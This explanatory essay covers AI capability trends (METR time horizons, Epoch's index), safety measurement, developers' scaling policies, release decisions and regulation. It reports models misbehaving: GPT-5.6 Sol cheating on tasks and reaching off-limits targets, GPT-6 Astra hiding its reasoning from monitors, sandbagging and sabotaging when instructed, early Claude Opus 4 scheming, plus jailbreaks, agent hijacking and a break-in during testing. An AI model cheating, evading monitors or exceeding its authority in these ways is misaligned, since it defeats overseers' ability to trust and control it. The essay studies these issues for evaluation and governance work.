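The time horizon of AI models rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that it doubled about every 207 days over that period, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days, and signs of faster growth since 2024.

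They were more confident in the doubling time than in any one horizon. If the human time for each task were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that affects long tasks more than short ones is worse, because it also distorts the doubling time.

METR's revision in January 2026 changed the measured trend somewhat. METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a GPT-4 version from 2023 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although neither model had changed. Because the older models' horizons fell and the recent ones' rose, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR retested only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer available and others needed a very different scaffold,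 so the points before 2023 still come from the old tasks.

The new estimates also became less certain as the horizons got longer:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

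The last row comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and METR published the others before it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Cotra, who works at METR, says the range is so wide because there were few very long tasks and the human times for them were more often guesses. People had timed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In May 2026 METR began warning that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

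Scoring also became a problem in June 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks and its horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives three results: about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. The first figure is the closest to what a user would get from a model that cheats, but none of the three is a good estimate of what the model could do without cheating.

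METR responded with a new set of tasks, many of them far longer, which Kinniment and colleagues used in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold each year, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months. But most of the times for human workers behind the new figures are estimates, so a horizon of 40 hours could be far off even if METR tested the models perfectly.

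An independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), carried the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people through the whole calculation. The doubling time never changed by as much as 10%, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the hardest tasks to its best people. If it had, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the real growth would be faster than the chart shows.

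### Work that software can't mark

The original tasks all have clear instructions and automatic scoring, so they suit models trained by trial and error on similar work. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks than on cleaner ones of equal length, but improved at a similar rate on both. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR reports similar exponential trends in other fields, with very different time horizons, but warns that much of the data is less robust.

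For the November update, METR added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task, models designed new evaluations, and the METR staff who scored them considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are too few of these tasks to show a trend, but Faisal notes that Claude Opus 5.5 came close to METR's standard for evaluation design, while every model was clearly below it a year earlier.

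The gap looks even larger in companies' own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates 80% horizons on real tasks from internal data that OpenAI and Google had published. Horizons projected from METR's chart for the same models were 33 times as long as the estimates from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. Naam also finds that the gap is growing.

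Part of the gap may come from who was timed. On some of METR's own programming jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A job that takes an employee ten minutes might take a newcomer two hours, and METR's horizons are based on newcomers' times. If the companies timed people who knew the work, that difference could explain much of the gap, but not why it grows. Epoch AI's experience also supports Naam. It gave six models real tasks from its own office, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

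### Joining overlapping tests on one scale

Timing people is expensive, and most benchmarks have no data on how long their tasks take people. Another way to build a long series is to link benchmarks through the models that have been scored on more than one of them.

Suppose model A scored 50% on an old test and model B scored 88%. On a newer, harder test, B scored 12% and model C scored 50%. A and C have no test in common. In log-odds, B is about 2 units ahead of A on the old test, and C is about 2 units ahead of B on the new one. C is therefore about 4 units ahead of A, so we can predict that C would have scored about 98% on the old test.

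This is a simple form of item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams. It assumes that one number is enough to describe a model's ability and, in this case, that a unit means the same on both tests. The results also depend heavily on B, the model that links the two tests. If B had seen some of the old test's answers and would otherwise have scored 73%, its real lead over A would be 1 unit, and C's would be 3. The same error would affect every later model joined to the scale through B. With dozens of models and tests that overlap in many places, one bad link matters less.

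Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks in this way. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These overall scores don't show that Fable 5.1 led Astra on software benchmarks, by 167 to 164.

### The dispute over units

A joined scale can continue after any single test has saturated, but its points are hard to interpret. Nobody can say what a model with 166 points can do that one with 164 can't, and the step from 140 to 150 may not be as large as the step from 150 to 160. The size of the steps depends on the assumption that success follows a logistic curve, and on which tests people happened to write. Test makers concentrate on questions that separate the models available at the time, which may stretch some parts of the scale. If several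 indexes draw on similar tests, they could all show the same false acceleration.

Claims about the speed of progress depend on the scale used to measure it. If an index stood at 140, 150 and 170 at the ends of three successive years, the rate of progress would seem to have doubled, from 10 points a year to 20. On a scale that counted those two steps as equal, the rate would be constant, though every model would keep the same rank.

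Anthropic has a policy threshold of this kind for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that it requires capabilities to improve at twice their fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, based partly on Epoch AI's index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't fully check the rest of the evidence.

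Defenders of these scales can reply that answering many useful questions doesn't require a unit. Stretching the scale doesn't change which model is ahead, or how many months one company takes to reach a level another has already reached.

To track how fast capabilities are improving, evaluators can tie the scale to something outside the tests, as METR does with the time tasks take people. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) says this measure makes very different tasks comparable, and takes the clear trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real. It also acknowledges that some tasks are trivial for people but hard for models, while others are hard for people but trivial for models. *BRIDGE* (2026) tries to extend the measure to other benchmarks without new human trials, by estimating a task's difficulty from models' results and converting it into human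 time.

The same proportional increase in time horizon can also reflect different gains in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for 26 models, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty did rise steadily over most of the range, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

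But when Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' estimated ability without using hours, adjusting only the zero point and unit size, the points almost exactly matched METR's original ones. So the overall trend doesn't depend much on the uneven stretch. However, both versions use the same tasks and much the same statistical model, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect longer tasks to follow the same pattern. A claim that progress has doubled in speed is better supported when several scales built from different tasks show it.

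### Whether safety has a comparable series

No published safety measure seems to have a record like that of the time horizon, which measures models going back to 2019 in a single unit. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, has some of the data such a record would need, but most of its long series measure capability. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, and the length of cyber tasks they could complete was doubling roughly every eight months.

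The report also measures safeguards by how long the institute's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a prompt or method that gets round a model's refusals across a range of harmful requests. They found one in every system they tested, but the time this took rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, a roughly 40-fold increase.

Expert hours are a good unit for measuring how hard safeguards are to break, because anyone can understand them and they relate directly to the time an attacker would need. But the attackers also change over time. Suppose a team needs five minutes to break one model in spring and 200 minutes to break its successor in autumn, a 40-fold increase. By autumn the team has better tools and could break the spring model in one minute, so the newer safeguards are 200 times as hard to break for the same people with the same tools. To separate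 the two changes, testers have to attack the old model again each time, which requires the developer to keep it running with its old safeguards. Even then, the results would measure only the difficulty of the first break, since the next person needs no skill once someone posts a jailbreak online.

Scores for misaligned behaviour have also become hard to compare over time for other reasons. Anthropic's Petri scores for Claude models go back to Sonnet 4.5, but those from before and after Petri 2.0 aren't directly comparable. Petri 2.0 uses more realistic scenarios, in which some models misbehaved less, at least partly because they missed opportunities to misbehave. To connect the two sets of scores, Anthropic would have to run both versions on the same models.

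Anthropic's blackmail scenario stayed the same, but its results stopped being comparable once Anthropic had trained models on similar cases. OpenAI's test of whether a model exceeds its authorised target reached the end of its scale even faster than FrontierMath did, when GPT-6 Astra scored 0%. The test can't measure further improvement, but it can still detect an important relapse, such as a later model scoring 5%. This makes a saturated safety test more useful than a saturated capability test.

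Epoch AI combines results from different capability tests into a single scale. Doing the same for safety would work only if safety tests mostly measured the same thing, and Desai and colleagues' results suggest that they don't. A combined safety index would probably depend heavily on which tests it included. Separate scales for narrower properties, such as resistance to jailbreaks or honesty about failed work, look more promising.

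METR may already have the data for one such series. It checks attempts on its tasks for cheating, first with software and then with human reviewers. The share of attempts in which each model cheated on the same tasks would be a simple measure of safety over time, and the problem with GPT-5.6 Sol would have appeared there as a result in its own right. The series would need careful interpretation, because a more capable model can find more ways to cheat and METR's reviewers may get better at noticing cheating. The reviewers could address the second problem by reviewing a sample of old transcripts again.

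A multi-year series of evaluation results would last longer if its owners ran the old and new versions of a test on the same several models before retiring the old one.

### What a trend can be used for

A trend is most dependable for predicting when the current test will no longer be able to measure new models. METR put Opus 4.5's time horizon at 5.3 hours, about 1.6 doublings below the 16-hour limit of its task set. At the doubling time METR had measured since 2023 (131 days), a model would pass that limit about seven months after Opus 4.5. At the doubling time measured since 2024 (89 days), it would take about five months. METR first posted a figure for Opus 4.5 in December 2025, and its warning about 16 hours followed less than five months later. Writing and timing long tasks takes months, so even a rough forecast is useful.

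A trend also helps a developer decide how far below a threshold to start preparing. If horizons double every 3.6 months and the developer tests every six, the next model could have a horizon about three times as long. The measurement may also be too low. For Opus 4.6, the top of the range was 5.5 times the estimate. Multiplying the two factors gives a margin of about 17, so a developer that has promised to act at 100 hours should start preparing when it measures about six hours. Most of this margin comes from the poor measurement, and better long tasks would shrink it.

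Extending the trend into the future has been less reliable. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues calculated that, on a naive extrapolation, models would reach a horizon of one month of work, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, models would reach it in the summer of 2027 with a doubling time of 3.6 months, or in early 2028 with one of seven months. Progress also outpaced Cotra's shorter-range forecast. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she raised her own guess to 24, but the leading models had reached about 40 by November.

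These forecasts were too low, but the data don't rule out the next ones being too high. METR prefers an exponential curve to one that levels off because it has seen no sign of slowing. It also explains that the early part of a levelling curve looks just like an exponential, so small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. No one can therefore tell from the data so far when growth will end, or whether it will speed up as models do more of the research.

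The forecast also applies only to tasks like those METR used. If real work stayed 33 times harder by this measure, as in Naam's figures for OpenAI, models would reach the same horizon on real work five doublings later. That delay would be a year and a half at the current pace, and longer if the gap keeps growing.

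## Acting on the results before and after release

A developer that has measured a dangerous capability, or expects one soon, has to decide how to respond. The rules for that decision come mostly from safety policies that developers wrote themselves and can change. California and the European Union now impose some duties by law, and the US government tests models' hacking ability if their developers agree.

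### What the developers have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised in July, has four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it could help people with basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons, and the second if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to design new ones. The third covers models that organisations rely on heavily and that could plausibly sabotage their work. A model crosses the fourth if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI is dramatically accelerating AI progress.

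For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. It doesn't promise to follow the industry list if other companies don't. Its firmest duties concern disclosure. Every three to six months, it must publish a risk report on its public models and its riskiest internal ones, explaining whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision.

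OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Two ratings trigger action. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" for severe harm and, since April, "tracked" levels for some harms that are significant but less than severe. A model might reach a critical level between two assessments, so Google also sets a lower alert threshold. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff judge how close it is to the critical level and write a response plan. They may add safeguards, or move the threshold if the model still seems far from the critical level. A model at a critical level needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal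 body must approve it before release.

None of the three policies sets a test score at which the company must stop. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and Anthropic thinks it is too early to specify which tests will show whether a model has crossed a threshold.

All three companies may also take their rivals' models into account. Google may count in a model's favour that another public model has the same capability and weaker protections, since its own release then adds less risk. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, according to AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Anthropic may argue that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway, but if that argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members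 own no stake in the company, must both approve.

Each of these clauses is reasonable alone, because holding back a model does little good if people can get the same help elsewhere. But together they let one careless release lower the standard for everyone, since each company can cite earlier releases to justify its own.

### What has loosened and what has tightened

Anthropic made its biggest change in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The 2026 version no longer promises to do this regardless of what rivals do. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models.

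Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that crosses the fourth threshold. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, which Anthropic must then match. The promise doesn't cover a close race in which at least one competitor lacks strong safety measures, which is the situation most likely to tempt a company to skimp on its own. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

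Anthropic had loosened its testing rules earlier. Its first policy, from 2023, required tests every three months, specified how much computing to use for elicitation, and set a sixfold safety buffer between tests. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval to six months and replaced the numbers with general requirements. Its public log of these changes (Anthropic, 2026) shows that it had not met some of the old requirements. One round of tests finished three days late, some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, and tests in one area weren't designed to establish the buffer. Anthropic judged that none of this posed much risk, and argued that the three-month schedule had pushed staff to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. That argument is fair, but the change also shows how easily a company can relax a rule it finds hard to keep.

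The July 2026 revision narrowed the meaning of "dramatic acceleration". Suppose capabilities still improve by 10 points a year, as they have in the past, but would now improve by only 4 without AI's help. AI would account for more than half of the progress, but the model would not cross the threshold on this ground because the overall pace hasn't risen. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should capture runaway improvement, and a steady pace may just continue.

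Other changes made Anthropic more accountable. The risk reports include models that only its own staff use, at least 200 employees see the unredacted versions, and an outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. Independent experts must review a risk report only if it both covers a model past the fourth threshold and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. A model could therefore cross a weapons threshold without compulsory outside review, although the Trust can ask for one. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, supports the added transparency and argues that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. It also warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

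OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework, saying it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced because the first version's Critical level had described a model that could talk almost anyone into acting on a belief against their interests. OpenAI also gave more attention to misaligned models inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls that a clear improvement, but objects that OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work, which leaves the commitment weak.

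Google's changes in April 2026 mostly tightened its framework. Besides the tracked levels, Google raised the recommended security for models that people could misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-funded criminals. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement, but says the new governance section is thin and the framework still depends on internal judgement.

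### Four releases that test results changed

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models. Its policy at the time required these protections if a model crossed a threshold or if staff had not yet determined that it was far enough below one. According to the system card, in a test of planning how to acquire biological weapons, people who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet. Anthropic couldn't rule out that this improvement crossed the threshold, so the second condition applied.

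The protections included classifiers that block dangerous answers, as well as stronger security for the model's weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that Anthropic had begun preparing them when its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't yet need them. Without that head start, the test result would have forced Anthropic to choose between a long delay and a release with weaker protections. But eight days before the launch, Anthropic had changed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that mass misuse was more likely to come from jailbreaks than from the few employees able to steal the weights.

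In July 2025 OpenAI gave its first High rating for biology to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a computer. According to the system card, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the rating as a precaution. OpenAI also added refusal training, constant monitoring and action against suspicious accounts. A month earlier, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had announced that its models were approaching this level and outlined the safeguards it was preparing.

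A stronger result led to a stronger restriction in April 2026, when Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. The model did so well on existing cybersecurity benchmarks that most could no longer measure its ability, according to *Section 3*, a summary of that part of its system card. More importantly, it could find unknown flaws in real software and write working attacks with little human guidance. Anthropic reported thousands of such flaws in critical infrastructure. It gave a limited group of partners access for defensive use and committed $100 million in usage credits. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's current policy concerns hacking, so those thresholds would not require it to restrict a similar model.

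OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led to the most extensive action so far. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that early tests meant it could no longer rule out a Critical rating for cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, the company's first at that level. The paper also reported that OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release.

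Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into Astra's training data. So it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in browser software that had become public between June and August. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws in its attacks. Finally, experts had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, where it again found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. This last result is the best evidence, because Astra can't have memorised attacks on flaws that nobody had published.

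Even so, the rating required judgement. One way for a model to reach Critical is to build attacks on "many" well-protected critical systems. OpenAI described only a few in its public account and didn't explain how many would be enough.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning, and initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI relied on separate classifiers and monitoring to catch the requests Astra didn't refuse.

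It also relied on evidence that Astra was less likely to go beyond its authority. *Path to Astra* reports that in tests simulating the benchmark behind the Hugging Face break-in, Sol tried to reach off-limits targets 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI adds that the figures are for the models without active cyber safeguards, so safeguards are unlikely to explain Astra's improvement.

However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage. OpenAI stresses that it had instructed the model to do this, and that Astra broke fewer rules than Sol overall. But the monitors are supposed to protect against a model whose good test results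 are misleading, so Astra's good behaviour in tests only partly addresses the evidence that the monitors can miss bad behaviour.

### Whether anyone has to act

One campaigner for a ban on superintelligence has argued that evaluations do more harm than good. He says they can prevent harm only if somebody has to act on the results, and that no law requires this. Until there is such a law, he thinks money and talent would be better spent on getting one passed. He also believes that no outside evaluation has ever forced a company to block, delay or restrict a model.

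The law has moved further than this suggests, though the main rules differ a lot:

| Rules | Who they cover | What developers must test | What they must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties limited to those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Catastrophic risks, by methods the developer chooses | A safety framework, summaries of risk assessments with each new model, the role of outside evaluators, and critical incidents |
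| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | The model itself, including adversarial tests, and the systemic risks it poses | Technical documentation and serious incidents, to regulators |
| US framework of August 2026 | Developers who volunteer | Hacking ability, before wide release | Nothing compulsory |

SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires openness. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for each violation, but the developer decides what the framework promises. Anthropic covers SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so the promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* aren't necessarily the ones California can enforce. The duty to report incidents also has gaps, because loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes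 death or injury, which would exclude many break-ins.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models come closer to what the critic wants. Since August 2025, providers of the most powerful models have had to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. Most leading developers have signed a code of practice that sets out one way to comply. Signatories agree to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They also report to the EU's AI Office on a model's risks before releasing it. The AI Act lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, but it doesn't set a capability level at which this must happen.

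Legal duties can also lead companies to restore commitments they have dropped. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explaining how it meets the Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026). Its risk tiers include harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion risk that the company had stopped tracking a year earlier.

The American framework is the weakest of the three. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House completed it in August under an executive order from June. The framework provides for cybersecurity tests of leading models before they become widely available, but developers can decline them.

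The claim about outside evaluators is harder to dismiss, because the developer made the decision in all four release cases. OpenAI bases its account of the Astra delay on its own tests and expert assessments. It had planned for government agencies and safety organisations to test Astra, but doesn't credit any of them with causing the delay.

Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised against releasing it. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card and released a later version in which it believed it had largely fixed the problem. Outside testing has also led developers to change safeguards. OpenAI reported in 2025 that American government testers had found a way to hijack ChatGPT agent, and that it fixed the fault within one business day.

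So the critic seems right that no outside evaluator has forced a company to hold back a model, but he goes too far if he means that outside findings have constrained nothing. The Mythos and Astra decisions also show that companies sometimes act on their own results, even when they give up a lot to do so. But acting is their choice, and outsiders can't easily count the cases in which a company did nothing about a worrying result.

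### Who has to prove what

The campaigner's second objection is that evaluations reverse the burden of proof. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, but disagree about how likely this is. In his view, that disagreement is reason enough to make developers prove their work safe before continuing. Evaluators instead let the work continue until someone shows that a particular model is dangerous. Since evaluators admit that they can't certify a model as safe, he thinks their job helps the companies more than the public.

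Others who work on AI safety have replied that the burden already lies with the public in most legal systems, because anything is allowed until lawmakers restrict it. Evaluations help persuade lawmakers and supply methods that a regulator could use from its first day. One of these people compares this with American drug regulation. Manufacturers did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962, after a disaster had caused public outrage, and the new rules built on decades of weaker ones.

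The objection is about the rule for acting on a result, and the same test can be used whether the rule requires proof of safety or proof of danger. Anthropic's policy in May 2025 required stricter protections unless the company could show that a model was far enough below the threshold, so an inconclusive test meant stricter protections. If the policy had required proof of danger, the same result would have allowed Anthropic to release Opus 4 with the old protections. Google's safety cases also put the burden of proof on the developer, although the developer judges its own case.

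One commenter who thought the campaigner had overstated his case added another argument against evaluations. Testers often have to report that a model can't yet do something terrible. Even if the report is accurate, a politician who hears it may stop worrying and later regret having waited. Evaluators can reduce this risk by saying how long they expect the finding to hold. They could remove it only by hiding reassuring results, and then nobody would have reason to believe the alarming ones.

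It is also unclear whether evaluations draw effort away from campaigning for laws. The critic doesn't estimate how much more legislation would have passed if the same money had gone to campaigning. His opponents point out that evaluators' work helped pass some existing laws, but they don't show that those laws would have failed without it.

### Testers who need the developer's permission

The third objection is that outside evaluators aren't independent. Developers decide who gets access, when, and under what confidentiality terms. Many evaluators used to work for the companies they test, or may want to later. According to the critic, insiders say they can't criticise a company publicly for fear of losing access.

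Defenders reply that regulators in specialised fields, such as finance, often hire from the industry because few other people understand it. They would rather judge evaluators by their conduct than by their friends and former employers. This is fair to individuals, but outsiders will find it hard to spot an evaluator that softens a finding to keep its access, because its report looks like one where the findings were mild to begin with.

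Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan supported part of the critic's argument when he told Axios that evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies because access is voluntary. He thought this led to both short testing periods and limited access. Some testers told Axios they now get days with a model before release instead of the weeks they used to get. Several groups may share one connection to the model with a usage cap, so they quickly run out of requests.

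A shorter testing period can greatly weaken the conclusions. Suppose testers are capped at 100 trials a day. In three weeks they could run 2,100, and if the model never misbehaved, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 0.14% by the rule of three. In three days they could run only 300, and the bound would be 1%. Slower methods, such as uplift studies, wouldn't fit into three days.

Tests are also becoming more expensive. The head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity benchmark based on serious unpublished flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and his company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million before any testing.

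Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers address some of these problems. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its revenue shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Reviewers receive a nearly complete version of the risk report, have 30 days to comment, and may publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential details. But Anthropic chooses the reviewers, subject to the Trust's approval, and they review a report that Anthropic has written. Reviewing the company's reasoning is useful, but it can't replace independent tests of the model. The agreements that OpenAI signed with four evaluators in November may help with independent testing, although they give evaluators less access than employees have.

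### Testing before the model is finished

The break-in at Hugging Face showed that a test can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. OpenAI concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products would probably have prevented the break-in.

Those safeguards could not help in an evaluation that was run without them. A capability evaluation may test a new model without safeguards on a task that requires dangerous skills. Such an evaluation needs stronger containment than ordinary use, even though the public has no access to the model.

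According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then let them resume one at a time under tighter controls. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It also strengthened the barriers between test environments and the internet, so that one compromised part should no longer be enough for a model to get out.

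Before the incident, OpenAI mainly monitored internal use and its leading training runs, and some other work with tools went unmonitored. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as Sol. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. In the most serious cases, staff should then pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A model could therefore continue for up to an hour, so OpenAI still depends on its barriers to limit what the model can reach in that time.

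Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued on X that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. Developers already let unfinished models run code and work on company systems. If the first serious test comes just before release, the model may have had this access for months. Problems found early can also be cheaper to fix, since the developer can change the training before spending the rest of its budget.

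The developers' policies reflect this argument to different degrees. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for models rated Critical, and for Astra it added an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it. Google requires an approved risk assessment before high-risk internal use of models that reach its levels for misalignment or automated research, but it doesn't require those deployment safeguards for further development. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than earlier models, but staff could already be using the model by then.

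Early testing takes computing power and staff time. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors. A model also changes throughout training, so a good result in March may not hold in April, and testing every saved version thoroughly would take more staff than anyone has. It would take less work to test before each increase in the model's access, such as before it first runs code, connects to the internet or works on the company's own software.

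Frequent tests also give the developer more chances to adjust the training until the score improves. The people who design the training should therefore not have access to the tests used to decide whether a model may go further.

Most of the legal duties still apply at release. California requires developers to publish their risk assessments when they deploy a new model, and the American framework provides for tests before a model is widely released. But California's SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, every three months by default. Astra went from OpenAI's first public warning to general release in less than four weeks, so a model could go through that whole process between two summaries.
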